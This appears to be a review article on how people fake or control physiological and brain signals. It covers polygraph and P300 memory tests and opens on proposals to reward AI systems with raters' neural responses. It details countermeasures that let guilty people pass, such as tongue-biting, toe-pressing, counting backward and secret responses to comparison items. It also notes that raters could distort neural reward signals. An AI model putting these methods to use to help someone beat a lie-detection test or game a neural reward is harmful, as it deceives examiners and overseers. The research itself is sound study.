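# Voluntary control and faking of neural and physiological signals

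## Body and brain signals, and what counts as faking them

People can change many of the bodily and brain signals that others use to judge what they know, feel or approve of. This is a known problem for the polygraph, or "lie detector", which records sweating, heartbeat and breathing during questioning, and for memory tests that rely on brain recordings. In neurofeedback, researchers deliberately teach people to change their brain activity by showing them a measure of it in real time. This ability now matters for artificial intelligence too. Several researchers want to train AI systems on people's brain responses, partly because they consider these responses involuntary.

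Developers already train chatbots on human feedback. Human raters compare or score a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the developers adjust the model until its answers earn a high score, or reward, from that program. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed recording the raters' brains while they work and adding a number derived from the recording to the reward, possibly along with heart rate and skin conductance. Donoso described brain data as "an automatic and unfiltered product of human cognition". Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm on recordings of the brain's response to errors. Kim valued this response because it is "automatically and involuntarily generated", so a person can give feedback without stopping to press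 a button. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, listed intent, duplicity and sycophancy among the states that brain data might reveal when behaviour does not.

"Involuntary" can mean that a response arises without a decision to produce it, or that the person cannot change the response. A sneeze is involuntary only in the first sense, because people can stifle or fake one. The first sense is enough for Kim's robot when the user cooperates, but catching a flattering or deceitful rater requires the second, which is a much stronger claim.

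### What the sensors record

Skin conductance is a measure of sweating. A device applies a small constant voltage across two electrodes and measures the current. *Emotion, attention and stress regulation as markers of resilience* describes a set-up that applies half a volt between two fingertips. When the sweat ducts fill with salty fluid, the skin conducts better, even if no sweat is visible. According to *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection*, sharp peaks appear one to five seconds after a stimulus, on top of a level that drifts over minutes or hours. The sweat glands are driven only by the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, which readies the body for effort or danger.

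Electrodes on the chest or a pulse sensor on a finger can measure heart rate. The sympathetic nervous system speeds the heart, and the parasympathetic nervous system slows it. When something significant appears, the heart usually slows for a few seconds as part of the orienting response, the body's reaction to anything that catches attention. This response is the main theoretical basis of the concealed information test, in which examiners infer knowledge of a crime from a stronger reaction to one true detail than to similar false ones. However, Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, pointed out that orienting should slow the heart for one to five seconds, whereas the slowing after a crime detail can last 15. Ben-Shakhar thought the effort of holding back a response could plausibly explain part of what these tests detect.

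A belt around the chest or abdomen records breathing. People who recognise a detail tend to breathe more slowly and shallowly for several seconds, and examiners measure this by the length of the breathing curve over a fixed time. Breathing is automatic, but anyone can control it at will, and changing it also changes the heart rate.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. These voltages come from large populations of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that are active at the same time, and the recording follows them within thousandths of a second. Much of the signal consists of rhythms. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual bands, from delta (1–4 cycles a second, prominent in deep sleep) through theta, alpha and beta to gamma (30–80, linked to demanding mental work).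 Researchers typically estimate a rhythm's strength over a window of 30 seconds, or as little as three, so these estimates track changes much more slowly than the recording itself does. Some of the signal is also easy to control. Alpha, at 8–12 cycles a second, is strongest in relaxed people with closed eyes, so a person can usually raise it by closing their eyes.

An event-related potential is the part of the EEG that follows a particular event at a regular delay. Three of them matter most here:

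- The P300 is a positive wave, roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a stimulus that is rare and meaningful to the person.
- The error-related potential follows when a person makes or sees an error. This is the response that Kim used.
- The feedback-related negativity comes about 250 to 400 milliseconds after feedback, and is more negative when the news is bad.

Each response is small compared with the background activity, so researchers average many repetitions or train a decoder to find the response in a single trial. A decoder is a program that turns a recorded signal into an estimate of a mental state.

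Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, which at first leaves more oxygen-poor blood around them. The vessels then let in more fresh blood than the neurons need, so the amount of oxygen-poor blood falls and the scanner registers a rise in the BOLD (blood-oxygenation-level-dependent) signal. The rise peaks about five seconds after the event that triggered it. This signal is sometimes misleading. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated blood flow and oxygen use separately in 40 people who did arithmetic or recalled their own past. In about 40% of the voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. During arithmetic,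 the signal fell in nine regions, but oxygen use did not fall significantly in any of them. A person who appears to have quietened a brain region in the scanner may therefore not have reduced its activity.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) tracks the same blood changes with light. Lamps on the head shine near-infrared light through the skull, and detectors measure how much comes back, which depends on the oxygen in the blood beneath. The equipment is cheaper than a scanner, and people can wear it. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used fNIRS recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot. They preferred the method partly because it resists some of the disturbances that affect EEG. But the blood response lags behind brain activity, so they fed their decoder four seconds of signal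 at a time.

Only electrodes inside the brain can pick up single neurons. They detect spikes, the electrical pulses, each lasting about a millisecond, that neurons use to signal over a distance. Surgeons implant such electrodes for medical reasons, so most human recordings come from patients, many of them with epilepsy. Mineault and colleagues compared how fast people have sent information through different channels. Implanted electrodes reached about 13 bits a second for decoded speech, fMRI about 7 for text, EEG 1.3 for free spelling and fNIRS less than 0.1, while ordinary speech carries about 39. They acknowledged that the tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, but the methods that a rater could wear at a desk carry little information per second.

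### Direct and indirect control

People can directly control their fingers, breath, jaw and eyelids. They can control sweat, pupils and most brain responses only indirectly, by doing or imagining something else that changes the signal. For example, *A Quantitative Investigation of Mental Fatigue Elicited during Motor Imagery Practice* cites evidence that the vividness of an imagined movement is correlated with the size of the skin response.

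People can control some automatic signals quite well by indirect means. Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback*, asked people to widen their pupils by imagining fearful or joyful scenes, and to narrow them by imagining safe ones and attending to their breathing. In a group of 25, instructions alone produced a measurable difference in pupil size before any training, and three days of practice with a display of pupil size increased that difference. In another experiment, 27 people who saw their own pupil size on the display did clearly better than 27 who practised the same strategies while watching a display driven by somebody else's. Heart rate was also higher when people widened their pupils than when they narrowed them.

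Whether a person intends to change a signal is separate from what kind of control they have over it. A countermeasure is anything a person does on purpose to change the result of a physiological or neural test. But people can also learn to change a signal without noticing, if something they like happens whenever it moves in a certain direction. A rater who has learned this way is not cheating, but the signal may no longer mean what it did when the researchers first trained the decoder.

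### Four routes to a false reading

The simplest method is to produce a response to neutral items, by biting the tongue or recalling an exciting memory whenever one comes up. The resulting sweat is real, but the examiner assumes a different cause. Ben-Shakhar judged this the most effective kind of countermeasure against the concealed information test, and thought the mental versions were the most harmful because examiners cannot detect them.

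A person can also suppress the revealing response by pushing a memory away or thinking hard about something else. This is harder than adding a response, since the person has to act on a reaction that begins within a fraction of a second.

Contamination changes the recording but not the response itself. EEG electrodes pick up eye movements and activity in the jaw and forehead muscles as well as brain activity, and head movement spoils a scan. This often happens by accident. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a decoder that estimates from EEG whether a person is satisfied with a generated picture. They discarded the last 0.3 seconds before each button press to keep the movement out of the data. A rater could produce similar disturbances deliberately.

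The remaining route is to learn control from feedback, such as a display that shows whether an attempt worked. Meissner and colleagues' participants could still change their pupil size after the display was removed, so people may be able to train in one place and use the skill where they are tested. This route overlaps with the others because people can use the learned skill to add or suppress responses. A single action can also combine routes. Biting the tongue, for example, produces a real sweat response, and in an EEG test the jaw muscles also contaminate the recording.

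A reading can also be false even if nobody has interfered with it. Santaniello and colleagues labelled their brain data by how a near-optimal control program rated the robot's actions, assuming that the person watching would have agreed. They said the labels might not reflect the watcher's true judgement. Any estimate of faking has to account for this kind of honest error.

### The difference score

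Some people sweat a great deal, and a frightened innocent may respond strongly to every question. Examiners therefore seldom interpret a response on its own. Most tests score a difference within the same person:

D = mean response to the critical item − mean response to the comparison items

In a concealed information test, the critical item is the true detail, called the probe, and the comparison items are similar false details, called irrelevants. A large D suggests that the person knows the true detail. P300 tests add a resampling step to check that D is reliably above zero. In the polygraph test that American police prefer, the critical item is a question about the crime, and the comparison question is another uncomfortable question. Innocent people should respond more to the comparison question, so their D should be below zero.

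In an invented example, a thief's skin conductance response averages 0.60 microsiemens for the words "gold watch" and 0.20 for four other objects, so the difference, D, is 0.40. The examiner counts any D above 0.15 as recognition, and the thief fails. If the thief bites the tongue at the other objects and raises their average to 0.55, D drops to 0.05 and the thief passes, although the response to the watch hasn't changed. The thief could also pass by halving the response to the watch, which gives a D of 0.10 (0.30 − 0.20), or by changing both averages moderately, to 0.45 for the watch and 0.35 for the rest. The thief doesn't need to act on every comparison item. Three responses of 0.20 and one of 1.60 also average 0.55, though an examiner who looked at the separate responses might well wonder about the large one.

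A test can therefore be faked even if the response it measures is automatic. The thief may have no control over the reaction to the watch, but the verdict also depends on the reaction to the comparison items, which the thief can control. The neural rewards proposed for AI often lack an explicit comparison item. Kim's reward, for example, is 1 − p, where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the watcher perceived an error. This reward still depends on a contrast between error and no error, which the decoder learned when Kim trained it on examples of both.

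### How researchers measure accuracy

Ben-Shakhar found only two published studies of the concealed information test in real criminal cases, both from the Israeli police. In one, the test correctly flagged 58% of people with knowledge of the crime (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 98% of those without it (its specificity). In the other, sensitivity was 80% and specificity 95%. The tests rarely flagged innocent suspects but missed many guilty ones, perhaps because the examiners used only about two questions per suspect, fewer than experts recommend.

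Both figures depend on the threshold the examiner chooses. A lower threshold for D catches more of the guilty but also accuses more of the innocent. The area under the curve avoids this problem because the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Zhang and colleagues' decoder, which was scored on single pictures rather than people, reached 0.879 and was right 80.7% of the time at its fixed threshold. The data came from ten volunteers who had no reason to mislead anyone.

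The effect size d is the difference between two groups' means divided by their standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the area under the ROC curve is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the laboratory studies that Ben-Shakhar summarised, the average d was 0.88 for heart rate, 1.73 for skin conductance and 2.55 for the P300. Under that assumption, these correspond to areas of about 0.73, 0.89 and 0.96. The P300 figure needs some caution because four fifths of the studies came from a single laboratory.

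In the same body of work, the average d for skin conductance was 1.89 when experimenters offered participants an incentive to avoid detection or simply told them to avoid it, and 1.45 when motivation was low. These averages come from different studies, so something other than motivation may account for part of the gap. But they show no sign that wanting to hide a memory helps people hide it. If anything, it made them easier to detect, and people who do beat such tests use a technique.

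## Raising the comparison responses in a polygraph test

The best-documented way to beat such a test is to leave the revealing response alone and enlarge the responses that the examiner compares it with, as the thief did in the invented example. Most experiments on this method concern the comparison question test, the polygraph test that American police prefer. The psychologist Charles Honts and various colleagues ran most of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same finding from several laboratories would be.

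### How the comparison question test works

The questioning is only part of the examination. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (Honts, Amato and Gordon, 2001) describes a session modelled on the practice of US federal examiners. The examiner asks about the person's health and sleep, puts the accusation to them and listens to their account of where they have been. The examiner then runs a demonstration. The person picks a number, tells the examiner which one, and answers "no" when asked about each number from one to seven, so that one answer is a known lie. The examiners in this experiment told every participant that the lie had stood out clearly. The demonstration is meant to convince people that the polygraph can catch them, and it does not count towards the verdict.

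The examiner next reads out all the test questions in advance. In a theft experiment, Honts and Reavy (2022), in *Effects of Comparison Question Type and Between Test Stimulation*, used questions like these:

- Relevant questions concern the crime: "Did you steal that missing envelope?"
- Comparison questions concern vague misdeeds in the past: "Prior to 2008, did you ever lie to someone who trusted you?"
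- Neutral questions serve as filler: "Are the lights on in this room?"

Almost everyone has lied to someone who trusted them, so an innocent person who denies it is probably lying, or at least worried, and should respond more to this comparison question than to the one about the envelope. A thief has more to fear from the question about the envelope. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an official American review of the evidence by the National Research Council, points out a weakness in this reasoning, which is that innocent people who fear a false accusation may also respond strongly to the relevant questions.

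During the questioning, sensors record breathing, sweating, relative blood pressure from a cuff on the upper arm, and often blood flow in a thumb. One run of 10 to 12 questions takes about five minutes, according to *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, and the examiner usually repeats the sequence three to five times.

To score the recording, the examiner compares each relevant question with a comparison question. In *A Discussion of Countermeasure Strategies and the Comparison Question Test*, Kuczek and Nelson (2022) explained how one common system scores the sweat response. A pair gets +2 if the comparison response is larger, −2 if the relevant response is larger, and 0 if the two are too close to tell apart. The sign is the reverse of the difference D above, where a high value pointed to guilt. Examiners also score the other channels, looking for a larger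 rise in blood pressure, reduced breathing or narrower blood vessels in the finger. They add up the points and compare the total with cut-off values. A high total means "truthful", a low one means "deceptive", and anything between is inconclusive.

### A "deceptive" chart becomes a "truthful" one

Suppose a guilty person answers three pairs of questions, and the examiner treats any difference below 0.10 microsiemens as zero. The numbers are invented.

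| Pair | Relevant response | Comparison response, normal | Score | Comparison response, enlarged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −2 | 0.90 | +2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.80 | +2 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −2 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Total | | | −4 | | +4 |

If the same thing happens in three rounds, the total goes from −12 to +12. With cut-offs at −6 and +6, the verdict changes from deceptive to truthful.

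The person does not need much precision. A difference of 0.30 earns as many points as a difference of 3.00, and even the weak attempt on the third pair removed two points of evidence against the person. But timing matters, because if the person added 0.50 to all six normal responses, every difference and every score would stay the same. Honts, Amato and Gordon likewise noted that in real tests, someone who damps or raises all the responses can at most hope for an inconclusive result. The person must therefore be able to tell the comparison questions from the others and use the countermeasure only on the comparison questions.

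### Experiments with trained people

For *Mental and physical countermeasures reduce the accuracy of polygraph tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) recruited 120 people from the general community. Twenty were innocent and 100 were guilty of a mock crime. The researchers trained 80 of the guilty people to bite their tongue, press their toes to the floor, or count backward by seven whenever a comparison question came up. An examiner then tested everyone using field procedures. About half of the trained people beat the test, and counting worked as well as the physical methods. The effect was strongest in the cardiovascular measures.

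Handler, Honts and Blalock (2015), in *A Literature Review of Polygraph Countermeasures and the Comparison Question Technique*, added that the trained people had been coached but had not practiced on a polygraph. They had never watched their own responses on a display. Feedback may improve this kind of control, but half of these people managed without it.

"Half" is a rough figure. With 80 trained people, a true success rate anywhere between about 39% and 61% would fit the result. The rate also depends on who reads the charts. Honts's 1986 dissertation may describe the same experiment, since its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 80. There, the original examiner passed 47.5% of the trained people and correctly failed 41.2%. A blind scorer, who evaluated the charts independently, passed 33.8% and failed 37.5%. This scorer was more cautious and passed fewer liars, but rated more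 of them inconclusive rather than catching more.

*The Detection of Physical Countermeasures* (Honts and Hodes, 1983) describes two earlier experiments with more modest results, which appear to be the ones that Honts, Hodes and Raskin published in 1985. In the first, 24 students who had stolen an examination paper learned either to bite their tongues or to press their toes to the floor. Training took at most 15 minutes and did not significantly change the examiner's scores or verdicts. In the second, 19 guilty students learned to do both at once. They trained for up to 30 minutes, took a practice examination, and could rehearse at home. The examiner judged five of them truthful and seven deceptive, and could not decide about the other seven. None of the untrained guilty students passed.

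Five out of 19 is 26%, but Honts and Hodes reported 42% because they left out the inconclusive results. Handler and colleagues gave 47% for the 1985 publication. These differences are a good reason not to compare success rates across the studies too closely. The reason the second experiment worked better is also unclear, because the researchers changed the method, the training and the practice all at once and added a blood pressure cuff.

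People did not need practice on an instrument to beat the test, however. In 1987, Honts, Raskin, Kircher and Hodes taught guilty people tongue-biting and toe-pressing without such practice, and 70% of them passed. None of the untrained guilty people passed, and the test correctly cleared 78% of the innocent. Computer scoring did not prevent this either. In a 1990 pilot study by Raskin and Kircher, about half of the people trained to combine muscle contraction with backward counting passed a computer-scored test.

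The same method works against the concealed information test, also called the concealed knowledge test. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996) tested 40 people after a mock crime. Pressing the toes to the floor reduced the test's accuracy more than counting backward by seven did. Only people who know the true detail can use this method, because all the items look alike to everyone else.

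Countermeasures only partly weakened this test. Ben-Shakhar noted that in two studies of it, mental countermeasures made the sweat response less useful but did not affect the breathing measure. Elaad and Zvi (2019), in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, reviewed several experiments and pointed out that guilty people who used countermeasures still responded more strongly to the true details than innocent people did. A test that measures several channels may therefore keep some of its accuracy. But the most vulnerable channel was sweating in these studies and the cardiovascular system in the 1994 experiment, so an examiner cannot pick one safe measure in advance.

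### Untrained attempts and written instructions

People without training often try to beat the test too, but it rarely helps them. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, analysed 65 people from four mock-crime experiments that offered cash for a truthful result. Sixty percent of the guilty said afterwards that they had tried to beat the test, most often by relaxing or controlling their breathing. Honts, Amato and Gordon later reported that none of them passed. They did not get more inconclusive results either. Overall, independent evaluators were right about 80% of the time, wrong 3% of the time and undecided in the rest.

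We would expect this from the invented chart, because relaxation and steady breathing affect the whole examination, while the verdict depends on the difference between two sets of questions. Dawson had found the same in 1980 with trained method actors, who used imagery and old memories to try to appear innocent. Excluding inconclusive results, the examiner judged every guilty actor deceptive.

In their 2001 experiment, Honts, Amato and Gordon asked 192 people what they had done during the test. Half of them had stolen an envelope containing a dollar, and everyone could earn another dollar by passing. Of the 96 guilty people, 86 had tried at least one countermeasure, as had 44 of the 96 innocent people. Most attempts were mental. Some of the thieves told themselves that they had not stolen anything because the researchers had told them to take the money. Trying a countermeasure made no significant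 difference to guilty people's scores, but innocent people who tried one averaged −3.91 points, compared with +4.55 for those who did not.

The researchers concluded that countermeasures harm the innocent. That may be right, but these people chose for themselves whether to use them. The innocent people who did may have been the ones who felt their hearts pounding at the relevant questions. If so, the cause of their bad scores was present before they began the countermeasures.

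Written information alone also seems to do little. In an experiment Rovner published in 1986, the test was right about 88% of the time for people who received an explanation of the test and possible countermeasures, the same as for people who did not. Accuracy fell to about 62% for a group who also practised on a polygraph. But according to Honts and Hodes, neither information nor practice significantly changed the outcomes for guilty people in this experiment. Accuracy also falls when innocent people fail, so the 62% may not mean that many more liars passed.

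In a more realistic study in 2007, Honts and Alloway gave half of their participants a published book about beating the polygraph and a week to study it. The book had no significant effect on the accuracy of a test that the US government developed for screening employees. Participants who said they had used countermeasures scored as less truthful, whether they were guilty or innocent.

Handler and colleagues concluded that no published research shows that information from countermeasure websites endangers the test, but one study in their own review makes this less reassuring. Ogilvie and Dutton analysed an experiment in which people read instructions from the internet, had to pass a written examination on them, and then curled their toes at the comparison questions. On average, the guilty people in this group got scores on the truthful side. Some of them had also practised with feedback from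 an experienced examiner, so the result cannot be credited to reading alone. The 2007 experiment, however, mainly tested the effect of owning a book rather than of having learned what is in it.

Honts, Amato and Gordon argued that the only demonstrated threat comes from hands-on training by an expert. In the experiments by Honts and colleagues, the expert was a research assistant, and in the two experiments that Honts and Hodes described, the training lasted no more than half an hour. Ordinary suspects may rarely have such a coach, but an intelligence service would have little trouble providing one.

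### Drugs

A drug that calms the whole body has the same weakness as relaxation, since it should damp the responses to both kinds of question. The little evidence available mostly fits this, though much of it comes from the concealed information test. According to the National Research Council, a 1981 experiment found that the tranquilliser meprobamate made guilty students harder to detect. In 1992 Iacono and colleagues tested the same dose and found no such effect. They also found none from diazepam (Valium) or propranolol, which slows the heart. An earlier experiment with diazepam and the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) had also found no effect.

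Studies of alcohol have had mixed results. Bradley and Ainsworth reported in 1984 that people who were drunk during the mock crime gave less revealing sweat responses in the later polygraph test, but being drunk during the test did not help. In 1994, O'Toole and colleagues found no such benefit, although drinking did affect people's memory of the crime. The Council thought it was too early to conclude that drugs make no difference, because researchers had tested few drugs, had tested them only on students, and had not compared doses.

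### Can examiners tell?

Polygraph examiners have long maintained that they can spot countermeasures. Honts and Hodes quoted this claim from several textbooks and teachers, then tested it. Their examiner had the advantage of knowing which methods the students might use and how many students would use them. After watching each student and scanning the charts, he recognised only 33% of the students who bit their tongues and 42% of those who pressed their toes in the first experiment. In the second, he recognised 53% of the trained students, but only one of the five who had passed the test.

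He also wrongly accused 33% of the innocent students in the first experiment and 27% in the second. These false accusations matter because examiners often take a countermeasure as a sign of guilt. Honts, Amato and Gordon cited an Ohio police examiner who testified in 1999 that people use countermeasures only to cover deception, but nearly half of the innocent participants in their own experiment had tried one. When three instructors from the US Defense Department's polygraph school rated the charts from that experiment, their ratings had no relation to who had used countermeasures (the average correlation was −0.01). They made 44 accusations between them, and almost half were against innocent people.

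Movement sensors detect physical methods much better than human observers do. Handler and colleagues described an experiment in which polygraph examiners played the suspects and made one hidden movement while a colleague counted from one to ten. The person running the test noticed 9% of the movements, an observer sitting directly in front noticed 36%, and a sensor on the chair detected 85%. In the 1987 experiment, electrodes over the jaw and calf muscles detected 90% of the people using countermeasures, and Raskin and Kircher's seat sensor detected everyone who used a physical method. Ogilvie and Dutton showed five experienced examiners the same charts with and without the sensor recordings. The examiners were better at recognising countermeasures with the recordings than without them, when they did no better than chance.

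The 1994 experiment is a partial exception. The muscle recordings were significantly larger in the groups that bit their tongues or pressed their toes, yet Honts, Raskin and Kircher described the countermeasures as difficult to detect even with instruments. Both can be true because an examiner has to judge one person at a time, and two groups can differ on average even when many of their members' recordings overlap.

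Practice varies between countries. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* describes a field polygraph with a movement sensor in the seat. In Japan, according to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*, examiners had not yet adopted such sensors. They watched for frequent movements, sighs and sniffs, told people to stop, and relied on recording several channels at once. Examiners can also decline to give a verdict. In *A Field Assessment of Automated Presentations of Polygraph Test*, Krapohl, Dutton and Pruett (2022) studied 415 examinations from a programme that monitors offenders. Examiners could record "no opinion" for charts they could not score, for instance because they suspected countermeasures.

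None of this equipment detects someone counting backward by seven. The National Research Council found no evidence that examiners can detect mental countermeasures. In the 1994 experiment, counting worked as well as the physical methods, so a person who expects a sensor in the chair can count instead of moving.

### The argument over what this means

The polygraph profession's main reply is that the experiments make countermeasures look easier than they are. Kuczek and Nelson pointed out that a guilty person has to reverse the whole pattern of responses, and that the added responses must look natural in their timing and size. An examiner may notice the regularity if the person uses countermeasures at every comparison question, but using them only occasionally may not change the total enough. They considered it speculative that voluntary effort could easily reverse the pattern. They offered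 no new experiment, and they acknowledged that an examiner who looks too eagerly for countermeasures may fail more honest people.

The reply is sound for clumsy, untrained attempts but weaker for trained people, because roughly half of them did what Kuczek and Nelson described as difficult, and examiners usually failed to notice. Handler and colleagues, writing for polygraph examiners in their professional association's magazine, conceded that countermeasures at specific questions can let substantial numbers of liars pass, and that no research had shown that examiners could reliably recognise them from the charts alone.

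Supporters and critics also disagree about how accurate the test is. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, concluded that it can be accurate, that laboratory results carry over to real cases, and that there was no sign of researchers leaving unfavourable results unpublished. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) disagrees, arguing that the quality of the research had hardly improved since the National Research Council's report and that the test's real error rate remained unknown. This dispute matters less for countermeasures than it may seem, because a test can be very accurate with people who do nothing to defeat it and still fail with people who have learned how.

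The National Research Council found a median area under the curve of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, well above chance, but this figure applied only to people without countermeasure training. It accepted that some countermeasures are fairly easy to learn and can make a deceptive person appear truthful, but it also listed serious gaps in the evidence. All the experiments used mock crimes with little at stake, most came from Honts and colleagues, and few checked whether a countermeasure had produced the intended bodily response. Real examinations might be harder or easier to beat than laboratory ones. The Council knew of no study in which examiners had systematically tried to detect and deter countermeasures.

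Its greatest concern was the screening of employees for security jobs, where real spies are extremely rare. Even perfect detection of countermeasures would not identify the spies. Suppose 10,000 employees include ten spies, who all use countermeasures, and 500 honest people who do the same because they fear failing by mistake. An examiner who catches every countermeasure and accuses nobody else has 510 suspects, and only about 2% of them are spies. Yet several agencies told the Council that they might treat people caught using countermeasures as if they had failed the test.

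Spies would be better prepared than anyone in these experiments. The Council thought that foreign intelligence services would probably try to train their agents to pass, and that biofeedback and conditioning, two ways of learning to control bodily responses, might produce countermeasures that nobody had studied. It found no research on people with both strong motives and long training. Its members asked about secret work on the subject, in open correspondence and in a classified briefing that some of them attended, but nobody told them of any.

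## Making irrelevant items stand out in EEG and fMRI memory tests

Tests based on brain recordings once seemed much harder to beat than the polygraph. In 1998, David Lykken, the psychologist who invented the concealed information test, thought countermeasures were unlikely to work against a version that used brain responses. These responses begin within a few hundred milliseconds, and Lykken wrote that nobody had shown that people could alter them at will. Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues (2004) quoted this prediction in *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* and reported a countermeasure that students learned easily.

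As in the polygraph test, the aim is to enlarge the comparison responses, but effort alone does not enlarge a P300. Although counting backward by seven worked as well as tongue-biting against the polygraph, Sasaki, Hira and Matsuda found it largely ineffective against a P300 test in 2002. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same in a pilot study. To produce a P300 to an irrelevant item, a person has to give that item some meaning.

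### How the P300 test reaches a verdict

Rosenfeld (2019), in *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception*, described one of the first experiments of this kind. Students pretended to steal one of ten items from a lunch box, then watched a screen that showed an item's name about every three seconds. They pressed a "no" button for every item, including the one they had taken, except for one the researchers had chosen beforehand. In nine of the ten students, the stolen item produced a P300 and the irrelevant items did not.

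Researchers call this the three-stimulus test because it mixes a probe, several irrelevants and a target. In the 2004 experiments, one word in six was a probe, one in six was a target, and the rest were irrelevants. People pressed "yes" for the target and "no" for everything else. They had to keep reading to catch the target, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who missed more than 10% of the targets.

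A large P300 requires a rare stimulus, but in the version with a single probe, each irrelevant word appears exactly as often as the probe. The probe is rare only compared with all the irrelevant words together, which appear four times as often. A guilty person groups the words this way because only the probe matters to them, while an innocent person sees the probe as another irrelevant word.

Even an innocent person's average response to the probe will differ a little from the average response to the irrelevants, so the researchers need to know whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. They cannot run the whole test a hundred times on one suspect. Instead, they use a method called the bootstrap, which resamples the trials they already have:

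1. A program draws probe trials at random until it has as many as the person completed. It puts each trial back after drawing it, so some trials come up twice and others not at all.
2. It averages the drawn trials and measures the P300 in that average.
3. It does the same with the irrelevant trials and subtracts the second P300 from the first.
4. It repeats all this 100 times and counts how often the difference is above zero.

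If the probe's P300 is larger in at least 90 of the 100 rounds, the examiner concludes that the person knows the detail. If it is larger in fewer than 90, the person usually counts as innocent. Some studies use a nearly equivalent rule, which requires the average difference to be at least 1.29 standard deviations above zero.

In an invented example, a thief's P300 to the probe is 3 microvolts larger than the P300 to the irrelevants, and the resampled differences have a standard deviation of 2 microvolts. Zero is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so about 93 of the 100 differences are positive and the thief fails. If the thief raises the response to the irrelevants by 1 microvolt, the average difference drops to 2 microvolts and only about 84 of the differences are positive. The thief now passes, although the probe still produces the larger wave. Unlike the polygraph test, this test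 has no inconclusive zone, so a guilty person who weakens the evidence slightly may pass.

An innocent person's count should average around 50, but individual counts vary widely. In *The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol*, Lukács, Weiss and colleagues (2016) resampled each person's data 1,000 times. The counts for 14 innocent people ranged from 244 to 964, and the person with 964 failed the test.

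### Secret responses to the irrelevant items

The target is an irrelevant word, but it produces a large P300 because the examiner has assigned it a separate button. A suspect could beat the test by privately assigning a response to another irrelevant word, such as wiggling a toe whenever it appears.

Rosenfeld and colleagues first tried this in 2004 with 33 students in three groups of 11. The guilty students carried out a mock crime, such as stealing a ring from a desk drawer, and learned six details of it thoroughly. The test included words from six categories, such as items of jewellery or colours of the paper lining the drawer. Students in the countermeasure group had a secret response for the irrelevant words in each of five categories:

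- pressing the left forefinger slightly harder against the leg
- doing the same with the left middle finger
- wiggling the left big toe
- wiggling the right big toe
- imagining that the experimenter slapped them in the face

They did nothing for the sixth category, which thereby became unusual too.

The test detected 9 of the 11 guilty students who used no countermeasure, but only 2 of the 11 who used one. It also flagged 1 of the 11 innocent students, so guilty students who used the countermeasure were flagged almost as rarely as innocent ones. Even with such small groups, the difference between the two guilty groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.009 (the paper prints 0.08, probably by mistake).

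The researchers also scored the recordings with an older method, which checks whether the response to the probe resembles the response to the target more closely than the response to the irrelevants. This method detected 6 of 11 guilty students with the countermeasure and 6 of 11 without it. The countermeasure did not lower the detection rate in this experiment, but the method missed nearly half of the guilty students even without it.

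In the second experiment, more advanced students took the test in three successive weeks, with their own birth date as the only probe. In the first week they knew nothing about countermeasures, and the test detected 12 of 13. In the second week they made a secret response to three of the four irrelevant dates and did nothing for the fourth, and the test detected 6 of 12. In the third week they took the test normally again, and it detected 7 of 12. The older scoring method did not help this time, detecting 9 of 13 in the first week and 3 of 12 in each of the later weeks.

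From the first week to the second, the P300 to the irrelevant dates grew slightly, while the P300 to the birth date shrank a great deal. The students had less attention left for the birth date because it was no longer the only meaningful date and they also had to remember which movement went with each date. In the polygraph test, by contrast, the response to the relevant question can stay the same.

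In 2008 Mertens and Allen reported the same weakness in a study that used a mock crime in virtual reality. Their detection rates were also well below the 85% or more reported in early P300 studies. Mertens and Allen's results are important as independent evidence because much of the research on P300 tests comes from Rosenfeld's laboratory.

The secret responses slowed people down. In the birth-date experiment, most students took more than twice as long to answer the irrelevant dates in the second week, and nobody's average time fell within the range of the first week, so an examiner could have noticed. But in a follow-up, the same students found it easy to delay all their answers equally, which removed the difference between the items. In the mock-crime experiment, the times of the two guilty groups overlapped, and the three fastest countermeasure users all passed.

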